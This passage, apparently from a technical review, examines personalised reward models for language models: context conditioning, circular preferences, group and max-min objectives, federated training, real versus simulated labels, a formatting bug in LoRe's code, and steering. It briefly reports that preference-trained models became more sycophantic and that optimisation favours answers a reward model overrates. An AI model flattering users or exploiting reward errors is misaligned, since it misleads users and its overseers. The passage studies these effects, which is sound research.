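PAL's second version has the same limit. The user's ideal point changes with the prompt, but only as a fixed mixture of prototype functions learned in training. A context-conditioned model can take the sentence "formal at work, casual at home" as input, but it then has to apply it correctly to each prompt.

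### Ambiguity that context resolves

Annotators sometimes disagree because they lack information. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the example of a medical question, where the better answer may depend on whether a doctor is asking. Annotators who don't know have to guess, which helps explain why two annotators often agree on only about 65% of pairs. Personal weights fitted to such choices could reflect an annotator's guesses about the asker rather than the annotator's own tastes.

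Pitis and colleagues propose settling the context z first and then judging the answers in that context. Let Δ be the true reward difference between two answers, averaged over the contexts in which people send the prompt, and Δ_z the difference in context z. With hats for the model's estimates, they show that

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z | x) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| · |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

The first sum is the error in judging answers when the context is known, and the second is the error in guessing the context. For example, if a technical answer is 2 points better for doctors and 2 points worse for everyone else, and 30% of askers are doctors, the true average difference is −0.8. A model that estimates both differences correctly but puts the share of doctors at 50% gives an average of zero. The first sum is then zero, and the second is 2 · 0.2 + 2 · 0.2 = 0.8, which is the entire error. Learning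 whether the user is a doctor would remove this error.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompts used to test the judging step, each with two answers and two contexts that lead to opposite preferences. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the criterion determines whether an answer about nutrition and history is better than one about the economics of the food industry. Each context comes as a short criterion or as a longer scenario from which the model has to work out what matters. The table gives accuracy on the test prompts.

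| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on such data | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 examples of each kind | – | 97% | 95% |

Without context, accuracy must be near chance because the data contains the reverse of every preference. With context, even the untrained models reverse most of their judgements, whereas Wang and colleagues' models seldom reacted to reversed labels. A written criterion states what the user wants, so the model doesn't have to infer it from labelled choices. The contexts here are also unusually clear, because Pitis and colleagues designed the data to avoid doubtful cases.

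One general description is less informative than a criterion written for the prompt. When GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the test pairs to match the preferences of five invented people, the trained Mistral model predicted the labels with 80% accuracy when given their full profiles and 53% without them. For the two people whose preferences conflicted with the model's defaults, the profiles raised accuracy from 31% and 37% to about 80%. When GPT-4 Turbo instead inferred each profile from the person's choices, accuracy was 64% with two choices, 70% with eight and 76% with 32, so a written summary can recover much of the full profile's benefit. But GPT-4 Turbo both made and interpreted the choices, which probably made the inference easier than it would be with real people.

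### Facts and instructions

A weighted sum represents a preference like a peanut allergy poorly. Unless some base function detects peanuts, no choice of weights can keep them out of a recipe. A developer could add a function for peanuts by hand, but not for every allergy, job, deadline and family member that users might mention. A weighted sum also allows trade-offs. If peanuts lower a recipe's score by 5 points, a recipe with peanuts still scores higher than one without them if it leads by 6 points on other qualities.

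A prompt can state the allergy in one sentence, or an instruction such as "always answer in French". This is a clear advantage of context over fixed weights, but a developer can use both. VAS can steer a model whose prompt already contains the facts, with the weights handling matters of degree.

Putting an instruction in the context doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. Pitis and colleagues told their judges to give higher scores to worse answers, so a judge that followed the instruction would seldom agree with the original human preferences. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39% of those preferences, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct with 35% and the trained Mistral model with 52%. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and today's models probably follow instructions more reliably. Failing to follow the context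 matters most for facts like allergies, where one mistake can do harm.

### Circular preferences

A person might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward r can represent this, because r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A) is impossible. A weighted sum of rewards still gives each answer a single number, so it has the same limit, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. DPO with context also has this limit, because its implied reward gives each answer one number for a given user context.

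Cycles in a group are a different matter, since they can arise when nobody's own preferences are circular. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies this old result from voting theory to reward models. Three people might rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. A shared reward can't reproduce these majorities, but two base functions can represent all three people:

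φ(A) = (1, 0), φ(B) = (0, 1), φ(C) = (−1, −1)

Weights of (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1) give the three rankings in turn. These weights average to (0, 0), so averaging the users would give every answer the same reward.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that one person's preferences can form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, a reader might pick the more detailed answer if the difference in detail is obvious, and otherwise the friendlier one. Suppose answers A, B and C have detail levels of 3, 2 and 1 and friendliness levels of 1, 2 and 3, and only a gap of 2 in detail is obvious. The reader picks B over A and C over B for friendliness, but A over C for detail. Any reward gets at least one of these three comparisons wrong.

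Context removes such a cycle only if the context changes between comparisons. A model can then use one ranking in a context where friendliness matters and another where detail matters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly suggests that cycles in language models' own choices may come from mixing several consistent rankings.

Another solution is to score pairs of answers instead of single answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer a vector v and computes the log-odds of a preference from both vectors. In two dimensions, the formula can be

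s(y, y′) = v₁v₂′ − v₂v₁′

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of s. With the vectors given above for A, B and C, s is 1 for A against B, B against C and C against A, so the first answer in each pair is preferred with probability 0.73. With 2k dimensions, the method can represent any pattern of preferences among k answers.

Huang and colleagues add an ordinary reward to this circular part, because the circular part alone can't always represent one answer that beats every member of a cycle. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combination improved on simpler models by a small margin, 1.23% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The method learns one set of preferences for everyone, and pairwise scores would complicate personalisation because best-of-N and VAS both need a score for a single answer. With a true cycle there may be no best answer, so Huang and colleagues train the language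 model towards a mixture of answers that no rival beats more than half the time.

It is unclear how often people have circular preferences about chatbot answers, but language models acting as judges do produce some. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o's choices among three long answers formed a cycle 4.7% of the time, Llama 4's 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's 15.3%, while random choices would form one 25% of the time. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) found that cycles became more common as the number of answers grew, and that judging one criterion at a time reduced them but did not eliminate them. GPT-4o also simulates the users in PReF's datasets, so a few of the preferences there may be circular, and no factorised reward can fit circular preferences.

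### What averaging does within a group

Sometimes a developer knows only a user's country or community, or wants one model for a whole team. The simplest approach is to treat the group as a single user and fit one set of weights λ_g to all its members' choices. A context-conditioned model can instead take the group's name as input. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park et al., 2025) does this with Reddit communities.

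*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a small transformer to a language model to predict a group's opinions from a few examples. Each example combines the language model's representation of a question and one possible answer with the share of the group that chose that answer. The transformer then predicts the shares for new questions, and the order of the examples doesn't affect its predictions. Training it on many groups lets it adapt to a group it hasn't seen, without changing the language model.

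With 15 or 20 examples per group, it matched survey answers from 22 US demographic groups 7.1% better than the next best method, which trained the language model itself to read the examples. For 14 countries, it beat the next best method by 8.4%. Putting the examples in the prompt of a model not trained to read them made its predictions worse than giving it no examples. These tests used multiple-choice surveys and language models from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about long answers or current models.

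All three approaches can hide a minority within the group. Suppose seven members have a weight of 1 on formality and three have a weight of −1. If two answers differ by one point in formality, the group chooses the more formal one 59% of the time, so the fitted group weight is 0.37. The three who prefer casual answers get formal ones, and the other seven get weaker steering than they would like. Predicting the 59% exactly, as Zhao and colleagues' module tries to do, doesn't identify which members prefer casual answers.

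The Bradley–Terry loss also gives little weight to strong feelings. Pitis and colleagues note that it combines hidden differences by the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. If nine people find answer A half a point better than B and one person finds it 10 points worse, A wins 56% of comparisons and gets the higher shared reward. Adding up rewards would favour B, because A's reward is on average 0.55 points lower. That calculation assumes that a point means the same to everyone, which choices alone can't establish.

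### Max-min objectives

Max-min objectives protect small groups by maximising the reward of the worst-off group. In a simple example, 80% of users are in one group, 20% are in another, and there are three possible answers.

| Answer | Reward for the large group | Reward for the small group | Average over users | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
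| y₃ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Maximising the average gives everyone y₁, and the max-min objective gives everyone y₃. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, trains one reward model per group and updates the language model for the group with the lowest reward at each step. Group Robust Preference Optimization applies this idea to DPO by giving more weight to groups with a higher loss. *APPA* (2026) argues that updating only for the worst-off group discards what the other groups contribute, and instead gives every group some weight at every step.

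The max-min answer depends on where each group's reward has its zero, which a Bradley–Terry model leaves arbitrary. Subtracting 1 from all the large group's rewards changes none of its preferences, but it makes y₁ the max-min answer. Developers therefore have to set a common starting point, for example by measuring each group's gain over the base model's answers. The objective also protects only the groups that developers define, so the three members who wanted casual answers would still be outvoted in their own group. Finally, y₃ is a compromise, whereas a model conditioned on the user can give y₁ to one group and y₂ to the other, so that everyone gets a reward of 1.

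### When individual weights make groups unnecessary

Bose and colleagues object that fixed categories overlook differences between their members. With enough choices from each person, individual weights capture those differences, and the group label adds little. With few choices, the group is a useful default. A developer can penalise a user's weights for differing from the group's, which for a single base function gives approximately

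λ_u ≈ (0.25n · λ_own + ρ · λ_g) / (0.25n + ρ)

Here n is the number of questions whose answers differ by one point, λ_own is the weight estimated from the user's choices alone, and 0.25 is the curvature that each nearly even choice contributes. With ρ = 1, the user's choices account for half of the estimate after four questions and 91% after 40.

Groups may also be unnecessary for training the shared part of a reward model. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, studied this with federated learning, in which each user's data stay on their own device. A server sends out a model, several devices train copies of it, and the server averages the results. Kim and colleagues simulated 40 users in four groups that wanted elementary or PhD-level answers, with or without humour. After 200 rounds, each user's device trained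 the model for ten more steps on that user's choices.

| Group sizes | Starting model | Accuracy before the ten steps | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | One model per true group | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | One model trained on pooled data | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | One federated model | 50.4% | 93.5% |
| 15, 15, 5, 5 | One model per true group | 92.1% | 91.5% |
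| 15, 15, 5, 5 | One federated model | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| 15, 15, 5, 5 | One federated model, groups sampled equally | 55.0% | 92.4% |

With equal groups, the federated model started at chance but adapted better than the models built for each group. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a skill that every user's copy of the model needs, which is detecting whether an answer is elementary or humorous, whichever the user prefers. Averaging the copies keeps this skill, while the opposite preferences cancel. The averaged model therefore starts close to neutral and can adapt to either preference in a few steps.

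With unequal groups, the preferences don't cancel and the model learns the majority's preferences. Its wrong predictions had an average reward gap of 27 points, compared with 2.3 when the groups were equal, and the ten steps corrected only 2% of them. Sampling the groups equally fixed this, and longer training mostly did too. After 400 rounds, the ordinary federated model also reached 90.6% with unequal groups.

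Kim and colleagues' full method, FedGD, finds the groups itself by training several models and assigning each user to the one that best predicts their choices. The groups needn't be exact. With two groups instead of four, FedGD separated users by level but not by humour, and accuracy after adaptation was still 91.0%.

Finding groups this way requires records that link several choices to the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that isolated pairwise choices can't reveal hidden types of annotator. For example, if half of a population ranks three answers A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, every pair splits 50/50. Every pair also splits 50/50 in a population where all six rankings are equally common. Only several choices from the same person, or a full ranking, can distinguish the two populations.

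The simulated users each had about 1,200 training pairs, so these results don't show whether groups are unnecessary for someone who has answered only ten questions. The gains were also much smaller for real annotators. On Reddit summaries judged by 34 people, FedGD reached 64.4% accuracy after 240 steps of personal training, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary federated model. With 50 test pairs per person, the difference is 24 more correct predictions out of 1,700, from a single training run.

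## Whether real people's data contain a learnable personal signal

Personal weights improve predictions only if people rank some answers differently and their choices contain enough information to show how. Simulated users usually meet both conditions, because researchers give them distinct tastes and can collect as many labels as they want. A real person may answer only ten questions, sometimes inconsistently, and may have much the same tastes as everyone else.

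### Many people or many answers

The main term of Barreto and colleagues' bound favours labels from new people over more labels from the same people. The full bound shows by how much. If m people each label n pairs, then for any fixed model, with probability 1 − q, the gap between training loss and true loss is at most

(1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm · (W/n + D))], where g = log(2/q)

As before, W is the variance within one person's choices and D is the variance between people. The table uses W = 0.1, D = 0.04 and 95% confidence.

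| People | Answers from each | Total labels | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.069 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.068 |

Spreading 1,000 labels over 1,000 people more than halves the bound, but collecting ten times as many labels from the same 100 people barely changes it. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, accuracy for new users did rise with the number of training users.

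Training picks the best model from a family, which makes the bound looser. If N models are enough to approximate every member of the family, g becomes log(2N/q). With N = 1,000, g rises from 3.7 to 10.6. Letting the reward differ between users enlarges the family, so a personal model may need more data when everyone agrees. When people disagree, a personal model can make up for this by fitting them better, and it may also reduce D by serving them more evenly.

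Reward factorisation can't use the best design in the table, one answer per person, because it also needs answers from each person to fit their weights. In their analysis, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting a user's weights as part of the model, so each person supplies some answers for fitting and others for measuring the loss. If fitting takes ten answers, a budget of 1,000 labels covers 90 people with one further answer each, which gives a bound of 0.122. The same budget covers 71 people with four further answers each, which lowers the bound to 0.101. With the same W and D, the best design for reward factorisation is therefore about 14 answers per person. PReF also needs several people to judge the same pairs.

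### Splitting shared tastes from personal ones

Most tests compare a personal reward model with a separately trained shared one, so a difference between them could come from the training method rather than the personal weights. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by training the shared weights λ̄ and the personal part δ_u together, then comparing results with and without δ_u.

The study used two datasets of people's own choices, Community Alignment and PRISM. The Community Alignment data came from a sample of 200 people who each had at least 50 usable preference pairs in English. The median was 225 pairs per person, which probably represents about 75 choices, because a choice among four answers gives up to three pairs. The PRISM data came from 1,029 people, with a median of only 15 test pairs each. A frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward, turned each answer into 4,096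 numbers, and every base function was a weighted sum of those numbers.

On Community Alignment, Skywork's own score predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices. The new model did 3.0 points better, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between runs. When Eldagla and colleagues set every δ_u to zero, accuracy changed by 0.07 points, well within the standard deviation of 0.19. The whole improvement therefore came from learning what these people liked in common. They also predicted each person's choices with a reward fitted to somebody else. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, that reward was about as accurate as the person's own.

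A penalty on δ_u can suppress real differences, but the personal part didn't help at any penalty strength tried, including zero. It also didn't help the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250, so a shortage of answers probably doesn't fully explain the result on Community Alignment.

People's shared tastes, by contrast, were easy to learn. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment participants into two groups and fitted a model to each. The first group's shared reward predicted 67.0% of the second group's choices, almost matching the 67.2% for the second group's own reward. But a shared reward learned from PRISM reached only 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the pretrained model's score. The tastes people appear to share may therefore depend on each dataset's prompts and how its answers were written.

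### New users with 5 to 50 answers

Eldagla and colleagues also trained on 140 Community Alignment participants and adapted the model to 60 others. They froze the base functions and shared weights and fitted only δ_u, with a penalty that pulled it towards zero. The tests of VRF and MRM did not include this simple baseline.

| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With fitted personal part | Difference, in points |
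|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never beat leaving the shared weights unchanged. The loss with five pairs is no larger than its standard deviation over three runs, so it is weak evidence that adaptation does harm. More importantly, even 50 pairs brought no gain.

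This can happen even if people do differ. Suppose their weights on some quality vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.3. Using the average for everyone then gives a mean squared error of 0.09. A nearly even choice between answers one point apart on that quality adds 0.25 to the curvature of the loss, so an estimate from n such choices alone has a variance of about 4/n. That is 0.8 after five choices and only falls below 0.09 at the 45th. Combining the average with the person's choices in the best proportion helps from the start, but after five choices it reduces the error only from 0.09 to 0.081. A penalty even slightly wrong for the data could easily cancel this benefit.

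### What the method could have detected

Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on their 60 simulated users to check that it can find personal tastes when they exist. A simulated user's own reward was 40 points more accurate than another user's, while the difference for real people was about zero.

In a second control, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in PRISM itself. They chose one direction in the 4,096-dimensional representation and replaced the existing preference along it with an artificial one, so that half the users liked that direction and the other half disliked it. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted signal to 83% with it. Personal rewards reached 88%, and a single shared reward reached 57%. PRISM therefore has enough answers per person to reveal a preference of this kind.

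However, the planted signal was very strong, at half the median distance between two answers' representations. If real differences between answers were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a typical difference along any one of them would be only 1/64 of that distance, and the planted signal would be 32 times as large. Real representations aren't that even, but the comparison suggests how much weaker an ordinary taste might be. Eldagla and colleagues report only one other strength, which was eight times higher, so the control doesn't show how faint a signal the method could find.

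The frozen reward model is another limitation. Skywork was trained on preferences without regard to who held them, which may have removed some of the information that distinguishes people, as probably happened with Barreto and colleagues' personal final layer. But Skywork's representation still distinguished the tastes of the 60 simulated users, which concerned qualities such as diversity and formatting. It therefore retains information about many of the obvious ways people might differ, but perhaps not about subtler ones, such as whether an argument seems fair to someone with a particular outlook.

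All these results come from one pretrained network and from rewards linear in its output. They make large, simple personal differences in these two datasets unlikely, but don't rule out small differences or ones that depend on the prompt in complicated ways.

### The error in LoRe's code

Bose and colleagues had reported much better results for LoRe on PRISM, with an accuracy of 71.0% against 62.5% for a shared reward. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the published code, they found that it stored the chosen answer in each pair as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected answer reached the reward model with added brackets and quotation marks. A model could use the brackets to tell which answer was chosen, even in the test pairs, because they had the same fault.

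Accuracy fell from about 98% with the faulty formatting to about 59% when both answers had the same format, no better than the pretrained reward model. The fault had also made all the base functions converge on the direction that detected the brackets. Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second error. LoRe's code can keep the base functions close to the pretrained reward, but it had taken that reward's direction from an unrelated internal layer.

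According to Eldagla and colleagues, Bose and colleagues confirmed in private correspondence that the formatting fault had affected their published accuracies. There seems to be no public correction or reply. The PRISM result is most clearly in doubt, because its corrected accuracy of 59% matches the pretrained model's. Bose and colleagues' code prepares PRISM, the Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM with three separate scripts, and Eldagla and colleagues don't say whether the other two scripts contain the same fault.

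It also isn't clear how the fault produced the published figures. A shared reward can detect brackets as easily as a personal one, so both should have scored close to 98%. The published table may come from a different version of the code.

Two later groups each prepared the data themselves and ran LoRe on it. The table shows LoRe's lead over a shared reward in percentage points, averaged over training users and new users.

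| Test | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | +8.5 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| Reddit, 100 pairs per training user | +5.6 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Reddit, 150 pairs per training user | +2.8 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | +7.4 | – | −1.4 |

Neither group reproduced the original lead on any test. Their results show no sign of the formatting fault, since every method they trained had an accuracy between 59% and 66% on PRISM. The usage example on the model card for Cai and colleagues' method, *Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)*, also formats chosen and rejected answers identically. LoRe kept its small lead on the Reddit summaries in both repeats. Each new user in that dataset supplied 50 pairs, compared with a handful in PRISM.

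### Gains on real and simulated labels

Sorting the reported gains by who supplied the labels shows a clear pattern. Except in the last row, they are for new users.

| Labels | Test | Method | Gain over a shared reward, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Community Alignment, 50 pairs | Shared weights plus δ_u | −0.5 |
| People | PRISM | MRM | +0.7 |
| People | PRISM | VRF | +1.4 |
| People | Reddit summaries | MRM | +1.3 |
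| People | Reddit summaries | VRF | +2.0 |
| Simulated | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | VRF | +4.6 |
| Simulated | 13 likes and dislikes | Reward-feature model | +7.9 |
| Simulated | UF-P-2 | P-TTT | +25.5 |

The gains grow with how much disagreement researchers build into the simulated users. Lee and colleagues' results show this within a single dataset, PersonalLLM. VRF's lead over a shared reward, averaged over training users and new users, was 4.9 points when each simulated user nearly copied one reward model, 4.0 points at a middle setting and 1.9 points when the users were much alike. Its lead with real people was similar to that last figure.

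Even the small gains on people's labels may not come from personal weights. VRF has a different training loss from the shared reward, and Lee and colleagues didn't test it with every user's weights set to the average or swapped with another user's. Cai and colleagues found that MRM was only slightly less accurate with one base function than with two, and that more than two brought no clear benefit. With one base function (J = 1), a personal weight can change someone's ranking only by reversing it, so much of MRM's lead over the shared reward may come from better training of the base functions.

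Methods that read a user's choices instead of fitting weights did no better on PRISM. Cai and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe, which has a language model write a description of the user from earlier choices and then judge new answers. It reached 63.4% for new users without further training and 64.5% with it, compared with 64.2% for the shared reward. These results make it less likely that linear rewards are the main obstacle. FSPO's accuracy on PRISM was much higher, but its test pairs overlapped with the choices in the prompt, so it doesn't count as an exception.

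Some tests on real labels are too small to detect gains of one or two points. *EXACT* (2026), which introduces a method for personalising answers during generation, uses ten PRISM participants with about 20 pairs each. Even if all 200 pairs were used for testing, an accuracy near 60% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

### How consistent people are

No model can predict choices that people wouldn't repeat. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

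These figures imply a limit on how accurately a model can predict people's choices. If a person comparing the same two answers twice picks the first with probability p each time, independently, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.68 when p is 0.8, and a perfect model of this person would be right 80% of the time. The limit is lower if some choices are completely firm and the others are coin tosses. A person with 36% firm choices also repeats 68% of their choices, but a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time. The limit for these ten people therefore lies between 68% and 80%, though 75 comparisons leave a wide margin of error, and people may be more or less consistent about other kinds of answers.

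If PRISM participants were similarly consistent, most methods, which reach 60% to 65%, could improve by at most 20 points, and possibly by only a few. Some of that improvement could also come from better shared rewards. This limit makes a large gain from personalisation harder to achieve, but it doesn't explain why Eldagla and colleagues' tests found no gain.

### PRISM participants two years later

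*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest test with real users, recruited 530 of the original PRISM participants, whose choices had trained the models. They came from 52 countries and had first rated answers about two years earlier. Each participant wrote an opening message and chose the best of four replies, each from a different unlabelled model. They then talked with all four models and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They did this for four kinds of conversation, including one about emotional wellbeing, which wasn't part of the original study.

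| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| P-DPO, with the participant's own learned code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| DPO on all participants' choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 with a description of the participant in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on everybody's choices accounted for three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal code added a statistically significant 1.46 points out of 100. But the two trained models didn't differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after the full conversation.

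The 1.46-point difference could also include effects of P-DPO training that have nothing to do with the individual, so the personal contribution could be smaller. Kirk and colleagues could have checked this by giving participants answers produced with P-DPO's generic code or another person's code. Outdated preferences probably don't explain why the difference was so small, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written about their preferences in 2023 still applied.

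Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalised. People with different tastes often ask about different things, so a model that learns what suits each kind of question also learns something about the people who ask it. The same could be true of shared reward models on PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts. This explanation is weaker for Community Alignment, where many people judged answers to the same prompts.

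The poor result for prompting is weak evidence about current chatbots. Kirk and colleagues used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and descriptions in the prompt led to shorter replies. First replies averaged 262 characters with prompting, 306 from the unmodified model and 355 from the two trained models. Participants generally preferred longer replies, and adjusting for length removed much of prompting's disadvantage.

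Participants shared some tastes that a developer wouldn't want to satisfy. The trained models scored half a point higher for sycophancy than the other two on a ten-point scale, and participants gave more sycophantic conversations higher ratings even after controlling for length. A shared reward can therefore predict choices better partly because it has learned that people like agreement and flattery.

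### How well GPT-4o stands in for a person

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, given the person's demographic details, stated values and instructions for how a chatbot should behave. Shenfeld and colleagues had used similar profiles to label PReF's version of PRISM, so the results indicate how closely such labels might match the real person's tastes.

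GPT-4o read each participant's four conversations and ranked them. Its first choice matched the participant's 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. As a benchmark, Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by the same participant's ratings, and the first choices matched 69% of the time. Across all pairs of conversations, excluding ties, GPT-4o agreed with the participant on about 61%, while the participant's ranking and ratings agreed on about 79%. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the models instead of reading the participant's, its agreement fell to about 56%.

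The average results were much more realistic. The relative strengths of the four models were almost the same in GPT-4o's rankings as in people's, with a correlation of at least 0.98. But when GPT-4o ranked the participants' own conversations, it placed the pooled model above the personal one, the reverse of the human result. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might imitate individuals better. In this experiment, simulated users' rankings could show that preference training helped, but they were inconsistent on whether personalising it helped further.

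## Whether a more accurate personal reward model produces better answers

Held-out pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a personal reward model, tests how well the model ranks two existing answers. The user benefits only if its scores also help a language model write better ones. When the reward model is used this way, it scores different text, and some of its mistakes do much more harm.

### Ranking finished answers and steering unfinished ones

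A reward model learns from complete answers, but some steering methods apply it directly to unfinished text. A base function that rewards brevity then scores every opening highly, because every opening is short. VAS avoids this by training value functions to predict the final reward, but accurate value functions also reproduce the reward model's mistakes.

Steering also leads to answers unlike those in the training pairs. If Ana chose only between answers with detail scores from 0 to 1, we can't tell from her choices whether she would like an answer that scores 3. A positive weight on detail still ranks that answer above one that scores 1.

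*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* explains that average accuracy offers little protection because optimisation can concentrate on the answers that the reward model overrates most. Suppose 1% of a base model's answers contain a phrase that adds 5 undeserved points, and all answers otherwise score about the same. Only 2% of random test pairs have the phrase in just one answer, so the fault barely affects accuracy. But best-of-16 picks an answer with the phrase 15% of the time, and best-of-128 picks one 72% of the time. Under the exact RLHF solution, 60% of answers contain the phrase with β = 1 and over 99% with β = 2.

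Personal rewards add another source of error, because a new user's weights come from few choices. Suppose J = 6 and the base scores of the base model's answers follow independent bell curves with variance 1. Steering with estimated weights λ̂ = λ_u + e then shifts the average scores by βλ̂. If the errors e average zero, the expected gains are

predicted gain = β(‖λ_u‖² + E‖e‖²), actual gain = β‖λ_u‖²

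With ‖λ_u‖ = 1 and a variance of 0.1 in each weight, the reward model predicts a gain of 1.6β, but the user's actual gain is β. The KL divergence from the base model is 60% larger than with the true weights, and the extra divergence doesn't benefit the user.

### Comparing output with what people wrote

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether better rankings lead to better text. Their factorised methods were LoRe, with two ways of training it, an adapted PReF, and PAL, which they could test only on ranking. They steered small language models with ARGS, which considers the most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest

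log π₀(a | s) + w · r_u(s ⊕ a)

Here r_u scores the unfinished text directly, and w sets how much that score counts. The paper's new measure, policy accuracy, is the share of held-out pairs in which this combination of probability and reward ranks the user's chosen answer higher.

Reward accuracy predicted policy accuracy poorly. On Reddit summaries, Kendall's τ between the two was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the language model. This means that roughly 54% to 65% of method pairs ranked in the same order on both measures, where 50% would indicate no association. Only eight methods had both scores, and τ would vary by about 0.3 around zero by chance alone, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate link. LoRe did well on both, with a reward accuracy of 82.6% and a policy accuracy of 81%.

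On PRISM, no personal method ranked answers for new users better than a shared reward. The shared reward reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for PReF, 62.5% for PAL and 60.3% for the better version of LoRe. Rezk and colleagues, like other groups, couldn't reproduce LoRe's published lead.

Pref-LaMP, a dataset built from researchers' abstracts and titles, tests the writing itself. The chosen title in each pair is the author's own, and the rejected one comes from another author's paper with a similar abstract. The steered model writes a title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words it shares with the real one. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The last column shows how often each method's reward model scored the steered title above the unsteered one.

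| Method | Held-out pairwise accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Win rate by its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | – | – | 45.5 | – |
| One reward for everyone | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| LoRe, weights and base functions trained together | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| LoRe, trained in alternation | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
| PReF, adapted | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
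| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 47.4 | – |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 | – |

The shared reward and the first version of LoRe differ by 19 points in accuracy but have the same ROUGE-1 score. The shared reward gave the higher score to the titles it had steered 99.9% of the time, although they were barely closer to the real titles than the unsteered ones. Judging steered text with the reward that steered it can therefore make a method look far better than it is.

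Retrieving similar examples of the user's work and putting them in the prompt gave the best result. Rezk and colleagues report in their summary that this beat reward-guided methods by 3 to 5 ROUGE-1 points, but their detailed results show a lead of 1.7 points with the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.9 with the 7-billion-parameter model. With the two smaller models, reward-guided methods were ahead by about 1.5 points. The trend suggests that retrieved examples would work better than reward-guided methods with today's much larger models.

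Reward accuracy may still matter despite these results. At all four model sizes, the shared reward, the first version of LoRe and a simple baseline with a small network for each user came within 0.05 ROUGE-1 points of one another. This suggests that steering changed the titles in nearly the same way whichever reward it used, perhaps because w was small. Rezk and colleagues didn't test VAS or best-of-N, and Pref-LaMP lacks the overlapping labels that PReF needs. GenARM, a reward model that scores text token by token, did no better, so scoring unfinished text may not be the only problem.

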